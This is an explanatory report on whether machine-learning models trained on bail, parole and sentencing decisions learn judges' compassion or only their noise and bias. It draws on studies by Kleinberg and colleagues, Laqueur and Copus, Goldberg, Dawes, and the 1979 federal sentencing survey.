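# Machine learning from judges' and clinicians' past decisions: does it capture compassion, or noise and bias?

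## What it means to learn leniency from past decisions

Judges and clinicians leave large records of their decisions. A machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new ones, can learn to reproduce those decisions closely. Some of the decisions are more lenient than the rule or the risk would suggest. For example, a judge may release a defendant who looked likely to stay in jail, or a doctor may admit a patient who does not meet the guideline for admission. It is unclear whether a model learns compassion from such decisions, or only the inconsistency and prejudice of the people who made them.

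Much of the evidence comes from bail and parole decisions. At a short bail hearing soon after arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, set an amount the defendant must post to be released, or keep the defendant in jail. Parole is the early release of a prisoner serving a sentence. A board hears the prisoner and grants or denies release. If it grants release, it usually sets conditions.

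### One release and its possible causes

A man who had missed court came before a magistrate at a bail hearing in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrate could grant a personal bond, which would release him without payment, or set a secured bond, which would hold him until he found the money. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,361 cases from this county and found that magistrates granted a personal bond in only 17.5% of them. This magistrate granted one and wrote down why. The man had said that he missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and that he knew his next date and would be there.

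That reason is about risk. Someone who misses court because he is locked up elsewhere has not run away, so the magistrate probably thought him a lower risk than his file suggested. Without the handwritten note, though, the row in the database has many other possible explanations. The magistrate might have felt for him after hearing about a sick child at home. Perhaps this magistrate habitually grants personal bonds to nearly everyone on that charge, or was in a good mood that morning, or trusted him because of his race. Nobody may even have meant to release him. In another Harris County case, the database records a personal bond, but the magistrate argued against one in the comments, and the form has boxes ticked for more than one type of bond.

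Judges see much that is never recorded in a database. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) list the information available to judges: the charges, the criminal record, in some places an interview about work and housing, and the defendant's demeanour and clothes, typically those worn at arrest. An *unrecorded fact* is anything the judge saw or knew that is missing from the data. New York judges often released defendants whose files suggested high risk. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom their model rated riskiest. They had data on the judges' decisions but not on the judges' estimates of risk, so they could not tell directly whether the judges had misjudged these defendants or had knowingly accepted the danger.

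In this report, *leniency* means a decision milder than the usual one for cases with the same recorded facts, whatever its cause. *Compassion* is leniency given because of the person's hardship or circumstances, so two judges can order the same release with only one of them acting out of compassion. *Noise* is unwanted variation between decisions in cases that deserve the same decision. *Bias* is an error or unfairness that leans the same way across many decisions, so averaging them does not remove it.

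The definition of noise here follows *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), which describes it as "variability in judgments that should be identical". Whether a difference counts as noise therefore depends on which judgments should be identical. Olivier Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that the word "unwanted" matters because variability is sometimes harmless and sometimes even desirable. His example of undesirable variability is two doctors who give one patient different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. A difference between two bail decisions does not show in the same way that one is wrong. If two defendants have identical files but one is nursing a dying parent, anyone who thinks the parent should count will not call a difference in their treatment noise.

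Leniency can also come from liking someone rather than from compassion, as when a judge releases a defendant for being charming. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested whether judges follow the law or their feelings about the people in front of them. Maroney, in *Why Choose?*, accepts that their experiments show that general feelings of like and dislike influence legal rulings, but denies that the findings extend to judicial emotion more broadly.

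A researcher who has only the court's database can find lenient decisions by comparing each decision with others on the same recorded facts, but she cannot tell whether the leniency reflects compassion, noise or bias. The database does not record judges' reasons, so it cannot show compassion. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Evan Nesterak that noise is a statistical phenomenon that nobody can identify in a single judgment. Variation becomes visible over many decisions, but the researcher still cannot separate noise from justified differences, because two cases with matching records may differ in a fact the database omits. Kahneman thinks that bias, unlike noise, can be recognisable in one decision, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman. However, the bias in that example is recognisable because the employer's motive is given, and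 a bail database does not record the judge's motive.

### From decisions to a model

*Imitation learning* means training a model to reproduce the decisions people made, not to predict what happened afterwards. The builder starts with a table of past cases. Each row holds the recorded facts, such as age, charge and earlier missed court dates, together with a label, and the label is the decision itself: 1 for release and 0 for detention, or 1 for a grant of parole and 0 for a denial. The program then looks for a function *m* that turns the facts *x* into a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts it to make a penalty as small as possible over all the cases. The penalty that Kleinberg and colleagues use, for a case with label *y*, is

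$$-[\,y \log m(x) + (1-y)\log(1-m(x))\,]$$

The penalty is close to zero when the function gives a high number to a person whom the judge released, and it grows without limit as the function becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose several cases have the same recorded facts. The function has to give them all the same number *m*. If the judges released a share *p* of them, the average penalty is −[*p* log *m* + (1−*p*) log(1−*m*)], which is smallest at *m* = *p*. The model therefore returns the share of those cases in which the judges released the person. Exact matches are rare in real data, so the model relies on similar cases and the number is an estimate. *Machines Finding Injustice* (Laqueur and Copus, 2020) interprets it as the percentage of judges who would release the person, provided the builder keeps the judge's identity, the time of day and other irrelevant circumstances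 out of the data.

In an invented example, judges released 30 of 100 defendants with identical files, ten of them because they had a sick child at home, which no clerk recorded. A model trained on these decisions gives all 100 defendants a 0.30 probability of release. The ten merciful releases raised everyone's probability from 0.20 to 0.30. A later defendant with the same file and a sick child also gets 0.30, and if the court releases only people above 0.5, he stays in jail. If the files had recorded the sick children, the model could have given such parents a higher probability.

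Laqueur and Copus describe a type of case that litigants win only 10% of the time, and attribute those wins to an unusually lenient judge, a lenient mood, or a judge's sense that a favourable ruling is due after a run of refusals. They would use the model to select decisions for review. If the model predicts a 10% chance of parole and the commissioner grants it, the decision lies 0.9 away from the prediction and would rank near the top for review. The distance is the same whether the commissioner acted out of compassion or carelessness. Human reviewers, who have the final word, can open the file and may find the reason there.

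A model can also learn from outcomes, such as whether the defendant missed a court date, and it then predicts risk. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguished "actuarial" models, which researchers fit to outcomes, from "bootstrapping" models, which they fit to the judges' own predictions. Every case has a decision, but some outcomes are missing. New York judges released 73.6% of the defendants in the data of Kleinberg and colleagues, and nobody knows what the others would have done if released. Outcomes are also hard to measure. Laqueur and Copus point out that police catch some groups more often than others for the same conduct, which inflates those groups' risk scores when the label is an arrest. Decisions are easy to record accurately, but a model trained on accurate records of prejudiced decisions still learns the prejudice.

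An outcome model does not account for compassion. If a judge releases a risky father for his child's sake and he misses court, the release counts as a mistake, whatever good it did the child. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because this matters less there, since New York law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of flight. They warn against applying the method to sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse also count, so a better forecast of reoffending would not show that sentences could be improved. Economists would call mercy in such a case an *omitted payoff*, something the decision-maker cares about that the measure of success leaves out. An imitation model's labels do at least include the merciful decisions, though they also reflect everything else that influenced the judges.

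### Copies that beat the expert

A model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. In a technique that Dawes named *judgmental bootstrapping* in 1971, the builder uses regression to estimate how much weight the expert gave each fact in past judgments, then applies those weights the same way to every case. This removes the inconsistency that comes from experts getting bored, tired and distracted.

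Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried this on 29 clinical psychologists who had judged, from the personality-test profiles of 861 patients, which patients were psychotic and which neurotic. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the typical psychologist's judgments correlated .28 with the real diagnoses, and the typical model's .31. Goldberg also worked out when the copy wins. Its advantage over the judge is

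$$\Delta = G R_e (1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here *R<sub>e</sub>* measures how well a weighted sum of the test scores can predict the diagnosis, *R<sub>s</sub>* how well such a sum can predict the judge's opinions, and *G* how closely those two sums agree. *C* measures whether the judge's departures from his own formula track the part of the truth that the best formula misses. So the term before the minus sign is the gain from consistency, and the term after it is the loss from discarding good judgment that did not fit the formula. With Goldberg's average values, the gain is about .07 and the loss about .05. The model is therefore slightly more accurate than the psychologists, but their departures from their own rules were not all noise. When Goldberg pooled the opinions of all 29 psychologists, the pooled opinion scored .35 and a model of it .33. Averaging had already removed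 most of the inconsistency, so modeling the pooled opinion brought no further gain.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes's 1979 look back at earlier work, gives a further reason for caution. An admissions committee's ratings of psychology graduate students correlated .19 with the faculty's later ratings (only 23 students could be compared), and the predictions of a model of the committee correlated .25. Dawes and a colleague then tried random weights, requiring only that each fact count in the right direction. Those averaged .39, and equal weights reached .48. A model can evidently predict better than the people it copies without capturing anything distinctive in their judgment, as long as it uses the right facts, counts each in the right direction and combines them consistently.

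All of these scores measure accuracy against an outcome or a later rating, so none of them measures compassion. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model of New York's judges chose better than the judges did, as measured by missed court dates for the same number of releases. A judge who knowingly takes a risk by releasing a mother with a newborn scores worse on that measure, however wise the release was.

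### Three tests for compassion

Agreement with the judges is also a poor measure, since a model can agree with them on all the routine cases and miss every act of mercy. Three tests fit the definition of compassion better, though they were devised for this question and are not an established standard. They concern what a model does with a case, so it could pass them without feeling anything.

A model that has learned leniency from judges should be lenient in the same cases where they were lenient out of compassion. Matching their overall rate is not enough, because a model could grant personal bonds to 17.5% of defendants, as the Harris County magistrates did, and pick the wrong people. The comparison needs cases where the judge's reason for leniency is known, for instance from hearing notes. Even if the model agrees with the judges in those cases, that is only weak evidence that it has learned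 their compassion. If judges relent mostly for parents of small children, and most such parents are in their twenties, a model that simply favours people in their twenties will often agree with the judges.

One test of whether a model has learned leniency is to change a single fact in a case and compare the outputs. Adding that the defendant has a sick child should move the output towards release, while changing only the defendant's name or race should have no effect. A model that receives no information about hardships can't pass this test, however well it matches the judges' decisions.

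The model should extend leniency to hardships that did not appear in its training cases. A judge who has relented for sick children, funerals and evictions would probably listen to a man who is the only carer for a disabled brother, even if no earlier defendant had given that reason. A model that has only stored a list of accepted excuses would show him no leniency. This is the hardest test to run fairly because judges also disagree about unfamiliar hardships, so several of them must consider the new case before anyone can say what the model should have done.

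## Judges given the same cases, and the proposal to average out their disagreement

Asking several judges to decide the same case is also the most direct way to measure how much they disagree. Court records rarely allow this comparison, because each defendant usually gets one judge and no two defendants are quite alike. Between September and November 1979, interviewers asked 264 US federal district judges in person to sentence the same 16 imaginary offenders. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the answers of 208 of them. Congress was considering a commission to write sentencing guidelines, and the researchers wanted to estimate how large a problem it would face.

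### Sixteen offenders on cards

Eight of the offenders had robbed a bank and eight had committed fraud. Each card gave seven facts: the offence, the offender's age, criminal record and role, whether he pleaded guilty, the money involved, and one fact specific to the crime. For robbery this was whether he had used a weapon and injured someone, and for fraud whether he belonged to a criminal organisation. The researchers used only extreme values, so an offender had either no record or 12 arrests and four convictions, and took either less than $1,000 or more than $100,000. They also balanced the cards so that half of the young offenders had a long record and half had none, which let them separate the effect of youth from that of a clean record.

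One card described a robbery that left a victim seriously injured. The robber was aged 18 to 24, had no criminal record, followed the lead of others, took less than $1,000 and pleaded guilty. Judges could choose any mix of prison, supervision and a fine, and had to state how much time the offender should actually serve.

The average sentence was 84 months in prison, 20 months of supervision and a fine of $1,536. These averages mean little by themselves because the researchers invented the mix of cases, but the differences between cases are more informative. Bank robbers got 33 months more than the average and fraudsters 33 months less. A long criminal record added 21 months, and a clean one took off 21.

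The best-known figures on the judges' disagreement come from a Senate committee that used the study to argue for guidelines. According to the committee's report, in the *Legislative History of the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1983*, the judges unanimously chose prison in only three of the 16 cases. In one fraud case the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life, and in another case the average was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years. A UChicago News podcast host later said the judges had "unanimously agreed on a prison term" in three cases, which sounds as if they agreed on its length, but the committee's figure covers only whether to imprison.

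The longest term in each case may come from a single judge, so these extremes exaggerate the ordinary gap. Kahneman and colleagues give a more typical figure of 3.5 years between two randomly chosen judges, where the average sentence was seven years. Other surveys also found wide ranges. In a 1977 survey cited in Econlib's review of *Noise*, 47 judges proposed sentences for the same burglary ranging from 30 days and a $100 fine to five years in prison.

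Clancy and colleagues concede that real judges get more than seven facts, and that the judges in the experiment might have disagreed less with more information. But the limited information helps in studying compassion because every judge saw exactly the same facts, so nobody can attribute a short sentence to something one judge knew and the data omit. The cards did, however, leave out most of what judges feel compassion about, such as sick children or dying parents, with youth the main exception.

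### Splitting the disagreement into parts

Kahneman and colleagues call the spread among the sentences that different judges give the same case *system noise*, and they divide it in two. *Level noise* arises because some judges are harsher overall. *Pattern noise* arises because judges weigh the features of a case differently, so that one is hard on robbers and another on fraudsters. The two parts combine as squares:

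$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

In an invented example, Judge A gives a robber ten years and a fraudster two, while Judge B gives each of them eight. A averages six years and B eight, each one year from the overall average of seven, so level noise is 1 year. B is harsher overall but easier on the robber. Every sentence is two years away from what the judge's average and the crime's average would predict, so pattern noise is 2 years. System noise squared is 1 + 4 = 5, so system noise is about 2.2 years.

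Clancy and colleagues divided the variation in their judges' sentences in a similar way, long before anyone used these names. One share followed the facts of the case, another followed the judge's overall tendency, and a third came from interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

| Part of the sentence | Facts of the case | Judge's overall tendency | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
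| Prison or no prison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

For the length of the prison term, the 21% corresponds to level noise. Clancy and colleagues trace 22.8 points of the 34% to judges differing in how much weight they gave a single fact, which is the simplest form of pattern noise. The rest of the 34% comes from more complicated combinations and from chance.

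Dividing their sums of squares by the 3,328 sentences the judges gave, then taking square roots, converts them to years. If all the interactions count as pattern noise, level noise is about 2.7 years, pattern noise about 3.4 and system noise about 4.3. System noise is larger than the 3.5-year gap between two random judges, probably because squaring gives extra weight to a few very long sentences.

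*Occasion noise* is variation within one judge, such as a harsher sentence on a bad day. Kahneman and colleagues treat it as a component of pattern noise, and Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, reproduce their second equation:

$$\text{pattern noise}^2 = \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

Stable pattern noise consists of differences in how judges react to particular cases that persist when they see those cases again. Separating it from occasion noise requires asking a judge to sentence the same offender more than once, which the 1979 interviewers did not do. Their 34% therefore includes both lasting and passing differences between judges. Some occasion noise may also be in the 21%, because a bad mood that lasted through the interview would have lengthened all 16 sentences and made the judge look harsh in general.

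### Whether pattern noise is error

A judge who is unusually gentle with young offenders adds to pattern noise. But judges in general gave offenders aged 18 to 24 about 14 months less than the older group, and that shared leniency belongs to the 45% of the variation that followed the facts of the case. If one judge took off 36 months for youth, only the extra 22 would count as noise. Differences in how judges treated age account for only 1.5% of the variation in prison terms, compared with 11.7% for differences in how they treated robbery and fraud. Most of the pattern noise that Clancy and colleagues could trace is disagreement about crimes and criminal records, and very little of it is about mercy to the young.

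Doherty and colleagues object to calling such differences noise. Their school of psychology has studied since the 1950s how people weigh evidence, and it calls a judge's stable way of weighing facts a "judgment policy". They think a policy reflects a person's goals, values and training, and that differences between policies are often honest differences of opinion.

The survey gives them some support. After the sentencing, interviewers asked each judge what they had hoped to achieve in four of the cases. One case was a fraud by a young first offender who had pleaded guilty but belonged to a criminal organisation. Of the judges asked, 55% aimed at rehabilitation, 21% at deterring this offender, 15% at deterring others and 9% at punishment. In the cases where goals made a difference, judges who aimed at rehabilitation mostly gave the shortest prison terms, and those who wanted to keep the offender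 away from the public mostly gave the longest.

Two things weaken this evidence. The judges named their goals after passing sentence, so they may have been explaining a penalty they had already chosen. Clancy and colleagues also counted some of these differences as significant at the 20% level, while the usual threshold is 5%.

Even level noise was partly related to judges' beliefs. Among the 116 judges who answered all the relevant questions, their views on punishment, their politics and the region where they sat accounted for about 40% of the variation in average prison terms. Liberal judges gave less prison time than conservative ones, and southern judges gave more than judges elsewhere.

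An earlier experiment is less encouraging for Doherty and colleagues. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Federal Judicial Center, 1974), 50 judges proposed sentences for offenders based on real files. For one extortionist, the proposals ranged from three years and no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The judges disagreed about how to treat some of the issues the cases raised, but this had no noticeable effect on the extent of the disparity in their sentences, so resolving those disagreements would have left most of the disparity in place.

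Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, described the result to UChicago News as a lottery in which the defendant's fate depends on the judge he draws. That complaint holds even if every judge is sincere. A judge who gives 20 years for extortion may have made no mistake by her own standards, but the man serving the sentence can still object that a colleague would have given him three. The case for reducing the variation in sentences therefore doesn't depend on proving that anyone erred, though it leaves open which sentence all the judges should converge on.

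Doherty and colleagues would have the judges resolve their disagreements by arguing about them. Their best example comes from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US agency that fines trucking companies for breaking safety rules. The agency noticed that its investigators set different fines for identical violations. In 2005 it brought investigators together and had each of them set fines for the same cases independently. A team that included one of the three authors then calculated how much weight each investigator gave to factors such as culpability and past conduct, and showed everyone the results. The investigators were surprised by how much they disagreed, and had not known which weights caused the disagreement. They argued about the weights, tested several versions, and settled on a formula that the agency put on its investigators' laptops.

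A group that works this way can decide to keep an unusual weight, such as extra leniency for the young, because somebody has to defend it or drop it, whereas averaging shrinks that weight without discussion.

### Synthetic crowdsourcing

Laqueur and Copus propose to do the averaging with a model, a method they call *synthetic crowdsourcing*. It extends judgmental bootstrapping from one expert to a whole court or parole board. They imagine a court in which every judge votes several times in every case, in the morning and in the afternoon, after her football team has won and after it has lost. The court then adds up the votes. No real court has the resources to do this, so they would simulate it by training a model on a real court's past decisions.

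The prediction averages over the judge's name, the hour and other irrelevant circumstances because the builder leaves them out of the data. Averaging cancels their effects only if these circumstances are spread more or less at random across the cases. If a parole board regularly sent its most promising prisoners to its most lenient commissioner, leaving out her name would not average out her leniency. Her leniency would appear in the model as an effect of whatever else those prisoners had in common.

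The model's inputs may include everything else, even facts the judges never used. Laqueur and Copus don't need the model to reason like a judge. They prefer machine learning to older regression models because it can search many more combinations of facts for the ones that predict best.

Their argument that the collective view deserves respect rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. Suppose each of *n* judges, with *n* odd, has the same probability *p* of being right and votes independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

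$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If a single judge is right 60% of the time (*p* = 0.6), a panel of three is right about 65% of the time and a panel of 101 about 98%. If *p* is 0.4, the panel of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. A larger panel magnifies whatever tendency its members share, including a bias.

Some evidence suggests that averaging makes judgments more predictable. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 16 insurance managers assessed job applicants from their files. Formulas fitted to the individual managers' judgments predicted their later judgments with correlations between .45 and .70. The correlation for the managers' average judgment was .74. Averaging had partly cancelled out their inconsistencies, but this does not prove that they picked good employees.

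The theorem applies less well to mercy than to guessing the weight of an ox, because it requires an answer that is right independently of the votes. Laqueur and Copus doubt that the law usually supplies an objective standard, so they count a decision as an error if most judges would think it one. Under that definition the majority is automatically right, and the theorem adds nothing. If there is a further truth about whether a prisoner deserves mercy, somebody would have to show that judges find it more often than not before applying the theorem.

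Laqueur and Copus would use the model only to choose which decisions to review. They call the distance between a decision and the model's prediction the "degree of error". A case with a prediction of 0.5 scores 0.5 whichever way it is decided, and they think reviewing such cases is more useful for developing the law than for correcting mistakes. A court might review decisions that score above 0.5 when it considers cases afresh, and only those above 0.8 when it has to defer to the first judge.

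No court can give every case a full second hearing, so appeal courts have to choose which cases to review. They currently do this mainly through filing fees and a quick look by staff, and Laqueur and Copus think both methods miss errors.

### Parole hearings in California

Much of this work uses data from California's parole board. Copus's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, demonstrates synthetic crowdsourcing on a dataset of the board's hearings. A separate chapter uses decisions of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to estimate how much judges disagree with each other.

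Laqueur and Venancio, in *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, used software to analyse more than 8,000 transcripts from every hearing between 2011 and 2014. They reported that over 35,000 Californians were serving life sentences with the possibility of parole, more than a quarter of the state's prisoners. The board must decide whether releasing a prisoner would pose an unreasonable risk to the public, and it may consider any relevant and reliable information. Commissioners have a file with the offence, a psychological risk score, the prison record and letters of support. They then question the prisoner, typically for two or three hours. Jennifer Shaffer, the board's executive officer, described their task as finding out "Who were you then? Who are you today, and what's the difference?"

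A transcript of that conversation contains far more information than a row in a bail database. If a prisoner talks about his dying mother, for example, a model can use what he said. But the commissioners deliberate in private, so a researcher reading the transcript can't tell which parts of it influenced them. The legal test also gives them a reason to describe any release as a judgment about danger, so a commissioner who released an old man out of pity could truthfully say that old men rarely reoffend.

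### When the outlier is an act of mercy

Merciful decisions are likely to be rare, and the method sends rare decisions to review. In an invented example, 100 prisoners have identical entries in the data, but five of them are dying, which the data omit. Every commissioner would release those five and refuse the other 95. The model gives all 100 a 5% chance of parole, so each of the five releases has a degree of error of 0.95. Laqueur and Copus interpret this number as the estimated share of judges who would disagree with the decision, but in this example none would.

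This mistake could not arise with the 208 judges, because they all read the same cards. If 5% of them had chosen probation, that figure would have reflected disagreement about the same offender. From court data, the model cannot determine whether a 5% release rate means that a few judges would release everyone with the same recorded details, or that all judges would release a few of those people for reasons missing from the data.

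Laqueur and Copus can answer that human reviewers make the final decision, and that reviewers who learn the prisoner is dying will presumably uphold the release. This is less reassuring if the commissioner did not give her reason, because the reviewers then see an unexplained release that the model rates as almost certainly wrong.

Their answer is also weaker if only a minority would show the mercy. Suppose only one commissioner in 20 would release a prisoner because his daughter needs him. The commissioner's colleagues would probably overturn her decision on review, and Laqueur and Copus accept this. They agree that minority views matter to the progress of justice, but they think appeals exist to enforce the view that most judges hold. They add that a model trained on recent decisions will follow judges as their views change. But that requires judges to keep making unusual decisions, and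 a commissioner who expects to be overruled may stop making them.

Much of the danger disappears if reviewers look only at refusals. The Recon project, which covers 35,105 California parole hearings, looks for questionable denials, so it cannot take a merciful release away from anyone. A court using the ranking that Laqueur and Copus propose would review surprising rulings, both favourable and unfavourable. But a parole board could calculate the same scores and review only its refusals.

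Reviewing refusals still does little for someone wrongly refused mercy. If a commissioner refuses one of the five dying prisoners, the decision matches the model's prediction and its degree of error is 0.05, putting it at the bottom of the list. Laqueur and Copus also suggest that courts could raise filing fees as the degree of error falls, to discourage hopeless appeals while still letting confident litigants override the model. The dying prisoner would then pay more to appeal than a prisoner whose refusal the model had predicted was unlikely.

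## New York City bail: a model of the judges that did better than the judges

Laqueur and Copus propose that courts review the decisions furthest from a model's prediction, which makes sense only if those decisions tend to be worse than the prediction. This is hard to check in parole and sentencing because people disagree about what a good decision is. It is easier to check for bail in New York, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of flight and records show whether the people they released came back to court.

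Kleinberg and colleagues obtained records of all arrests in the city from November 2008 to November 2013. Many arrests never led to a bail decision, for instance because the police issued a ticket with a court date or the case ended at the first hearing. That left 758,027 defendants. The researchers set aside 203,338 for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Their models used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates. They kept race out of the models and had no data on jobs or families. They use the word "crime" for whatever the law asks a bail judge to predict, so their "crime" figures for New York count missed court dates.

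### Outcomes only for the people judges released

Kleinberg and colleagues' first model predicts who will miss court. In the 2018 journal version, they estimate that using its risk scores to decide whom to release would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or that the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. The summary of the 2017 working paper gave nearly the same figures, 24.8% and 42.0%.

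These gains rest partly on guesswork, because no one knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. In their example, judges can see gang tattoos that the data omit, and they never release a young defendant who has one, so every young defendant with a known outcome has no tattoo. A model trained on those outcomes would rate all young defendants as fairly safe, and a court that relied on it would release the tattooed ones too.

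When a model recommends jail for someone the judge released, researchers can look up whether he missed court. But when it recommends release for someone the judge jailed, they have to guess whether he would have. For their main estimates, they assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. They also tried the most pessimistic assumption, that the most lenient judges had jailed only people who were certain to miss court. This lowered the estimated reduction in missed court dates from 24.7% to 14.4%.

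Comparing judges with each other avoids the guess. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so judges who work in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week get similar cases on average. Kleinberg and colleagues grouped hearings by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 groups with at least five judges. Within each group, they ranked the judges by how many defendants each released and divided them into fifths. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the other fifths released 6.6, 9.6, 13.5 and 22.3 percentage points fewer. Because the defendants were alike on average, those gaps reflect differences between the judges, which is an example of level noise.

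The researchers could then start with defendants released by the most lenient judges, because the outcomes of those defendants were known. They used a model to pick some of them for jail until the release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. They then compared missed court dates under the model's choices with those under the stricter judges' choices.

### A model that never saw an outcome

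Kleinberg and colleagues ran this test with their risk model, and then with a second model that is more relevant to compassion. They trained this second model, a *predicted judge*, only on the judges' decisions, to estimate the probability that judges would release or detain a person with given recorded facts. They gave it no information about who missed court, so any relationship between its output and risk comes from the judges' own behaviour.

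They ranked the people whom the lenient judges had released by their predicted probability of detention, and detained from the top of the list. The second-most-lenient fifth of judges had cut missed court dates by 9.9% by detaining 6.6 points more defendants than the most lenient fifth. Detaining the same number in the predicted judge's order would have cut them by 13.4%. Alternatively, the predicted judge could have matched the 9.9% by detaining only 4.7 points more. These figures come from the 2017 working paper, which has the same comparison for each stricter group:

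| Group of judges | Extra detention | Cut from a random draw | Cut the judges achieved | Cut with the predicted judge | Cut with the risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 points | about 8% | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third fifth | 9.6 points | about 12% | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 points | about 16% | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 points | about 27% | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

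The random draw is a rough calculation added here for comparison. Someone in jail can't miss court, so jailing a tenth of the released defendants by lottery would remove about a tenth of the missed dates. The column therefore divides the extra detention by 82.9%. By this estimate, the stricter judges did two to four points better than a lottery, and the predicted judge did five to 13 points better.

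Kleinberg and colleagues say that the predicted judge achieves roughly half the risk model's gain. That is fair if the gain is measured by the number of people spared jail. The judges needed 6.6 percentage points of extra detention to match the second fifth's 9.9%, while the predicted judge needed 4.7 and the risk model 2.8. If the gain is measured by missed court dates prevented, the predicted judge achieves between a third and a half of it.

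Some of the predicted judge's advantage could come from averaging many judges' decisions, which also helped when Goldberg combined his psychologists' opinions. To test whether averaging explained all of the advantage, Kleinberg and colleagues built a separate model for each of the seven judges with the most cases. They used each model to choose further detentions from the same pool, and all seven did better than the stricter judges.

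This is good evidence that the crowd effect doesn't explain all of the models' advantage. However, the researchers compared each model with whole groups of stricter judges rather than with the judge it copied. If the seven busiest judges were better than their colleagues at spotting people who would miss court, some of the models' advantage would come from that skill. Goldberg avoided this problem by scoring each psychologist against a model of that same psychologist.

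Kleinberg and colleagues also report that a model of the judges did better than the judges themselves in a national dataset of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. That dataset does not identify the judges, so the researchers could not start from a lenient group, and this result is harder to interpret than the New York one.

The test first detains people whom a lenient judge released even though judges usually detain defendants with similar files. This order matters for the question of compassion because these releases are the clearest cases of leniency in the data. Jailing these people prevented more missed court dates than jailing the people whom the stricter judges had picked. So the most unusual releases went, on average, to people who were likely to miss court. If judges had made these releases because they knew something reassuring about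 the defendants, more of those defendants should have come to court.

### What the model discards

The part of the decisions that a model of the decision-maker fails to predict is the *residual*. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute much of it to unrecorded facts, and they think these facts led the judges astray. They write the judge's estimate of risk as *h*(*x*, *z*), where *x* stands for the recorded facts and *z* for the unrecorded ones, such as demeanour. Averaging over the unrecorded facts gives

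$$\hat{h}(x) = E[\,h(x,z)\mid x\,]$$

If unrecorded facts such as demeanour help judges to forecast, *h* should predict missed court dates better than *ĥ*, and if they only distract, it should predict them worse. The researchers cannot observe *h*, so they compare the judges' actual decisions with the predicted judge. The predicted judge did better, so they infer that the unrecorded facts acted as noise. They point to psychological research suggesting that people give too much weight to vivid impressions, such as eye contact, and too little to duller but more informative facts, such as past behaviour.

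The predicted judge's better performance shows only that the noise in the residual outweighed the signal. It doesn't show how much signal there was. Goldberg's formula allows a model of a judge to outperform the judge even if it discards a good deal of sound judgment. For example, a New York judge may have been right to trust a man who missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and wrong to trust three others who looked her in the eye. A model that ignores all four impressions will do better than she did, even though one of them was right.

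Another test by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that judges' impressions of defendants added little useful information to the files. The same judge releases more people in some months and courthouses than in others. If she does so because those defendants made a good impression on her, and she reads people well, they should miss fewer court dates than predicted from their files. The researchers found no such pattern. The estimated effect was 0.012 with a standard error of 0.012, indistinguishable from zero.

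They also point out that released defendants missed court about as often as the risk model predicted, even those with the highest scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had trained the model on released defendants. Its predictions would fit other released defendants even if the judges had skilfully kept the riskiest defendants in jail. The result does show that the high-scoring defendants whom judges released were risky, since 56.3% of the top 1% missed court.

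Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm and found that a few were skilled at using unrecorded facts. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seem to have made more use of relevant private information and to have overreacted less to striking events. A model trained on all the judges would average the skilled judges' decisions with those of the other 90%.

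Besides demeanour, the New York data leave out the judge's mood and anything else that varied from one hearing to the next. The predicted judge excludes all of these factors at once, so its better performance can't show which of them made the judges' decisions worse.

Some of the residual may not come from the judge. Kleinberg and colleagues treat bail as a single decision to release or jail, and they count a defendant who cannot raise the bail money as jailed. Suppose a judge sets the same bail for two men with identical files, and only one of them can pay it. The database shows one release and one detention, and the difference looks like inconsistency by the judge.

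The researchers checked whether judges had accidentally released risky defendants by setting bail too low to hold them. Among defendants released without bail, the riskiest 1% missed court 59.2% of the time, so the judges had evidently meant to release many risky people. But this check doesn't cover low-risk people who stayed in jail because they were poor.

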